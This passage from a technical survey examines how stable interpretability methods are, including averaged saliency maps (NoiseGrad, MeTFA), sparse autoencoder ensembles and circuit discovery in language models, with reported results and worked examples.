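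*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) weights each method to make the average as stable as possible. On convolutional networks, the result was more stable than any single method or any other average tested, which is unsurprising because the weights were optimized for the same measure. If an edge detector were among the methods, this procedure might give it most of the weight.

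### Averaging over a model's weights

NoiseGrad, introduced by Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, adds noise to the network instead of the image. It multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1, computes the gradient map of the altered network, and averages the maps from several such networks:

φ_NG(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x; W·ηᵢ), with the entries of each ηᵢ drawn from N(1, σ²).

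Bykov and colleagues recommend raising σ until the network loses about 5% of its accuracy above chance. They describe the altered networks as a rough sample of the models the training data support.

These networks are all close to the original, so NoiseGrad can give a very different explanation from averaging over retrained models. In the example with interchangeable inputs, noise turns the weights (1, 0) into (η, 0), and the average stays at (1, 0). So NoiseGrad is faithful to the original model in this example, but it gives no information about the other model that training could have produced.

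NoiseGrad can still describe something that the original network doesn't do. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is inactive at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.1, so its gradient there is (0, 0). With σ = 0.2, the unit is active in about 37% of the noisy copies, and the average gradient across all the copies is about (0.42, −0.31).

Bykov and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photos. To measure faithfulness, they blacked out random sets of 32 pixels and correlated each set's total score with the drop in the network's output. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the image.

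| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | NoiseGrad | FusionGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | 0.341 | 0.347 | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| Max-sensitivity (low is good) | 0.076 | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Share of top scores on the digit (high is good) | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

NoiseGrad cut max-sensitivity by 71% and improved faithfulness by 0.023, which is small next to the standard deviation of about 0.15 between images. This supports the view that stability and faithfulness can improve together, but it also shows that the gains can be very unequal.

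The maps also passed a randomization test, but the test required only that they not be perfectly correlated with the maps of a randomized network, so a correlation of 0.95 would have passed.

### Testing which scores persist under noise

MeTFA, from Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, uses a statistical test to find the pixels whose scores persist when the image is noisy:

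1. Add random noise to the image several times, 10 by default, and compute a map for each copy.
2. Choose a threshold that separates important pixels from unimportant ones.
3. For each pixel, count the copies in which its score is above the threshold.
4. Call the pixel important if a count that high would be unlikely for a pixel whose median score is at or below the threshold.

If a pixel's median score is at the threshold, its score in each copy has an even chance of exceeding it. The probability that at least 9 of 10 scores exceed the threshold is then 11/1,024, or about 0.011, and the probability that at least 8 do is about 0.055. A pixel therefore needs at least 9 scores above the threshold to be significant at the usual 5% level. A second version of MeTFA produces a smoothed map by computing a confidence interval for each pixel's median and averaging the scores that fall inside it.

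The test requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, and a few extreme scores have little influence. But a real minority of scores can also have no effect on the median. For example, a pixel that scores 1 on 40% of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0.

MeTFA improved stability. For RISE, which scores pixels by covering random parts of the image, it reduced the standard deviation of the scores under noise from 0.116 to about 0.05. MeTFA's smoothed gradient maps also varied 2% to 11% less than SmoothGrad's.

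Gan and colleagues measured faithfulness with insertion and deletion tests. Insertion adds an image's pixels to a blank picture in order of their scores, and deletion removes them from the full image in the same order. The overall score is the average output during insertion minus the average output during deletion, both relative to the output for the full image. They also introduced a robust version, which runs the same tests on noisy copies of the image. The table gives averages over 1,000 images for RISE and two other methods.

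| Method | Standard score, before and after MeTFA | Robust score, before and after MeTFA |
|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM | 0.466, 0.433 | 0.539, 0.864 |
| RISE | 0.401, 0.374 | 0.378, 0.846 |
| IGOS | 0.236, 0.277 | 0.251, 0.281 |

MeTFA made two of the three methods slightly less faithful on the standard score, but it improved all three on the robust score, two of them greatly.

The robust score's design partly favors MeTFA, because it evaluates a map over a region of noisy images instead of one image, and MeTFA summarizes maps over such a region. But the score also depends on how the network responds, so a stable but wrong map would score badly, and the test is not circular. MeTFA also did well when the test used a different kind of noise from the one it had averaged over.

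The size of the gains is a separate problem. The robust insertion score for RISE rose from 0.86 to 1.30, and an average above 1 means incomplete images often got a higher output than the complete noisy image. The noise had probably lowered some of the complete images' outputs so much that dividing by them inflated the score.

Gan and colleagues suggest that the original maps did better on the standard score because they overfit to "non-robust features or artifacts". But if the network relies on such features to classify the clean image, a faithful map of that image should include them. The robust score is better for learning which parts of a scene a camera system relies on under ordinary sensor noise, while the standard score is better for investigating one misclassified photo.

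MeTFA also improved the standard measures on a text classifier. The tool it smoothed there relies on random sampling, so some of the improvement may have come from removing the tool's own noise.

### Combining sparse autoencoders

Researchers can combine SAEs by bagging or boosting. Bagging trains several SAEs separately, with different seeds or samples of data, and averages their reconstructions. Boosting trains them in sequence, each on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct, and adds their reconstructions.

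Rieger and Hansen's equation gives a more useful guarantee for bagging than for saliency maps, because here T is the original activation, which researchers know. The averaged reconstruction is at least as accurate as the typical SAE's. But the guarantee doesn't cover the latents. The ensemble keeps all of them, so eight SAEs with 64 active latents each give 512 active latents to interpret. If two SAEs rebuild the same direction from different pairs of latents, the ensemble contains both pairs at half strength, though one latent would have been enough. Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionary avoids some of this duplication.

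Boosting can recover features that the first SAE left out, but it can't correct an error that doesn't affect the reconstruction. In the absorption example, a merged latent reconstructs p + c exactly, so the next SAE has no residual to learn from on that input.

### Circuits averaged over prompts

To find a circuit, researchers usually estimate how much each connection (edge) in the model contributes to a behavior on each of many prompts. They average these estimates over the prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages. This assumes that the model handles all the prompts in the same way.

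Suppose a model has two paths, and each one alone produces the output on half of the prompts. Each path scores 1 on its own half and 0 on the other, so both average 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 drops both, and the resulting circuit explains none of the prompts. A threshold of 0.4 keeps both, and the result looks like one mechanism with two parts, although no prompt uses more than one of them. Averaging can also remove a path that matters on every prompt. If a path raises the output on half of the prompts and lowers it equally on the rest, its average effect is zero.

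Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that merging happens in practice. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in a given box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's behavior, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

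| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is as faithful as the separate ones, so it is impossible to tell from its scores that it combines two mechanisms. About 28% of its edges are in both separate circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, and 55% are only in the box circuit.

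Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks by varying the wording, complexity or subject of the prompts. For 136 pairs of variants, they checked whether each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. Both circuits did in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The pairs where only one worked are ambiguous, since one mechanism may include the other.

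### Why circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues studied EAP-IG, a widely used method that estimates edge scores from gradients. They computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When they used a faster gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. The approximation therefore adds variation to what already comes from the model.

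Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either. When they resampled the prompts, the average overlap was 0.56. It ranged from 0.33 for a version of Llama 3.2 1B on naming a later year to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on matching verbs to subjects. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap averages above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

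Many of the unstable circuits were also poor explanations. On two of the three tasks, the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% to 80% of prompts. But more accurate circuits could also be unstable. On the year task, six of seven choices of settings gave circuits that disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts. Two of these shared less than 10% of their edges with a reference circuit, so accuracy alone could not determine which circuit to believe.

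A better estimate of the edge scores removes some of this variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) noted in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that EAP-IG multiplies an edge's total change in activation by its average gradient as the input moves from one prompt to another. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of this path, where the gradient is 2, and then stays at 1, where the gradient is 0. The average gradient is 1, so EAP-IG gives a score of 1 × 1 = 1, although the true contribution is 2. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step, which gives 2. CEAP's circuits from different samples overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

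Circuits found with CEAP still differed between prompts with different wording. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that a single complete circuit for a task may not exist. The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues did not clearly solve the problem. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but on one of the two tasks tested, the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks rose by a similar amount.

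Different edges don't always mean different mechanisms, though. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying sequences of common or rare tokens. The circuits had different edges, but edges found for one frequency range usually worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Rai and colleagues' results also suggest that overlap is a poor predictor of whether circuits work on each other's prompts. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs where both circuits did, 0.55 where only one did and 0.45 where neither did. Testing a circuit on the other circuit's prompts is more informative than counting shared edges.

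Some circuits are stable across samples of prompts. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits that track whether something is alive, using three different samples of prompts in each of four models. Within each model, the circuits found from different samples had overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0.

### Consensus circuits and separate circuits

One response to unstable circuits is to keep only the parts that recur. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats the search with many combinations of settings and sorts edges by how often they appear into a core, a group that depends on the settings, and noise. As the paper notes, these frequencies depend on which settings the researcher included. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which studies image classifiers, repeats the search on randomly reduced datasets and keeps only the components that appear often enough. The resulting circuits were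 highly stable across seeds.

Both approaches can remove accidental edges, but consensus doesn't solve the problem of two paths. In nearly every large sample of prompts, both paths would average close to 0.5 and fall below a threshold of 0.6, so the researcher would keep getting the same incomplete circuit. A strict consensus can also leave few edges. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for the year task in GPT-2 small, 464 edges appeared in at least one of the 330 circuits, but only 7 appeared in more than 80% of them.

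Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before averaging. They cluster prompts by which edges matter for each one, then find a separate circuit for each cluster. In the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit worked on the other's prompts, the clusters largely separated the two variants. In four of these pairs, the new circuits clearly specialized in different variants. Random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping, so it seems to detect only the clearest differences between mechanisms.
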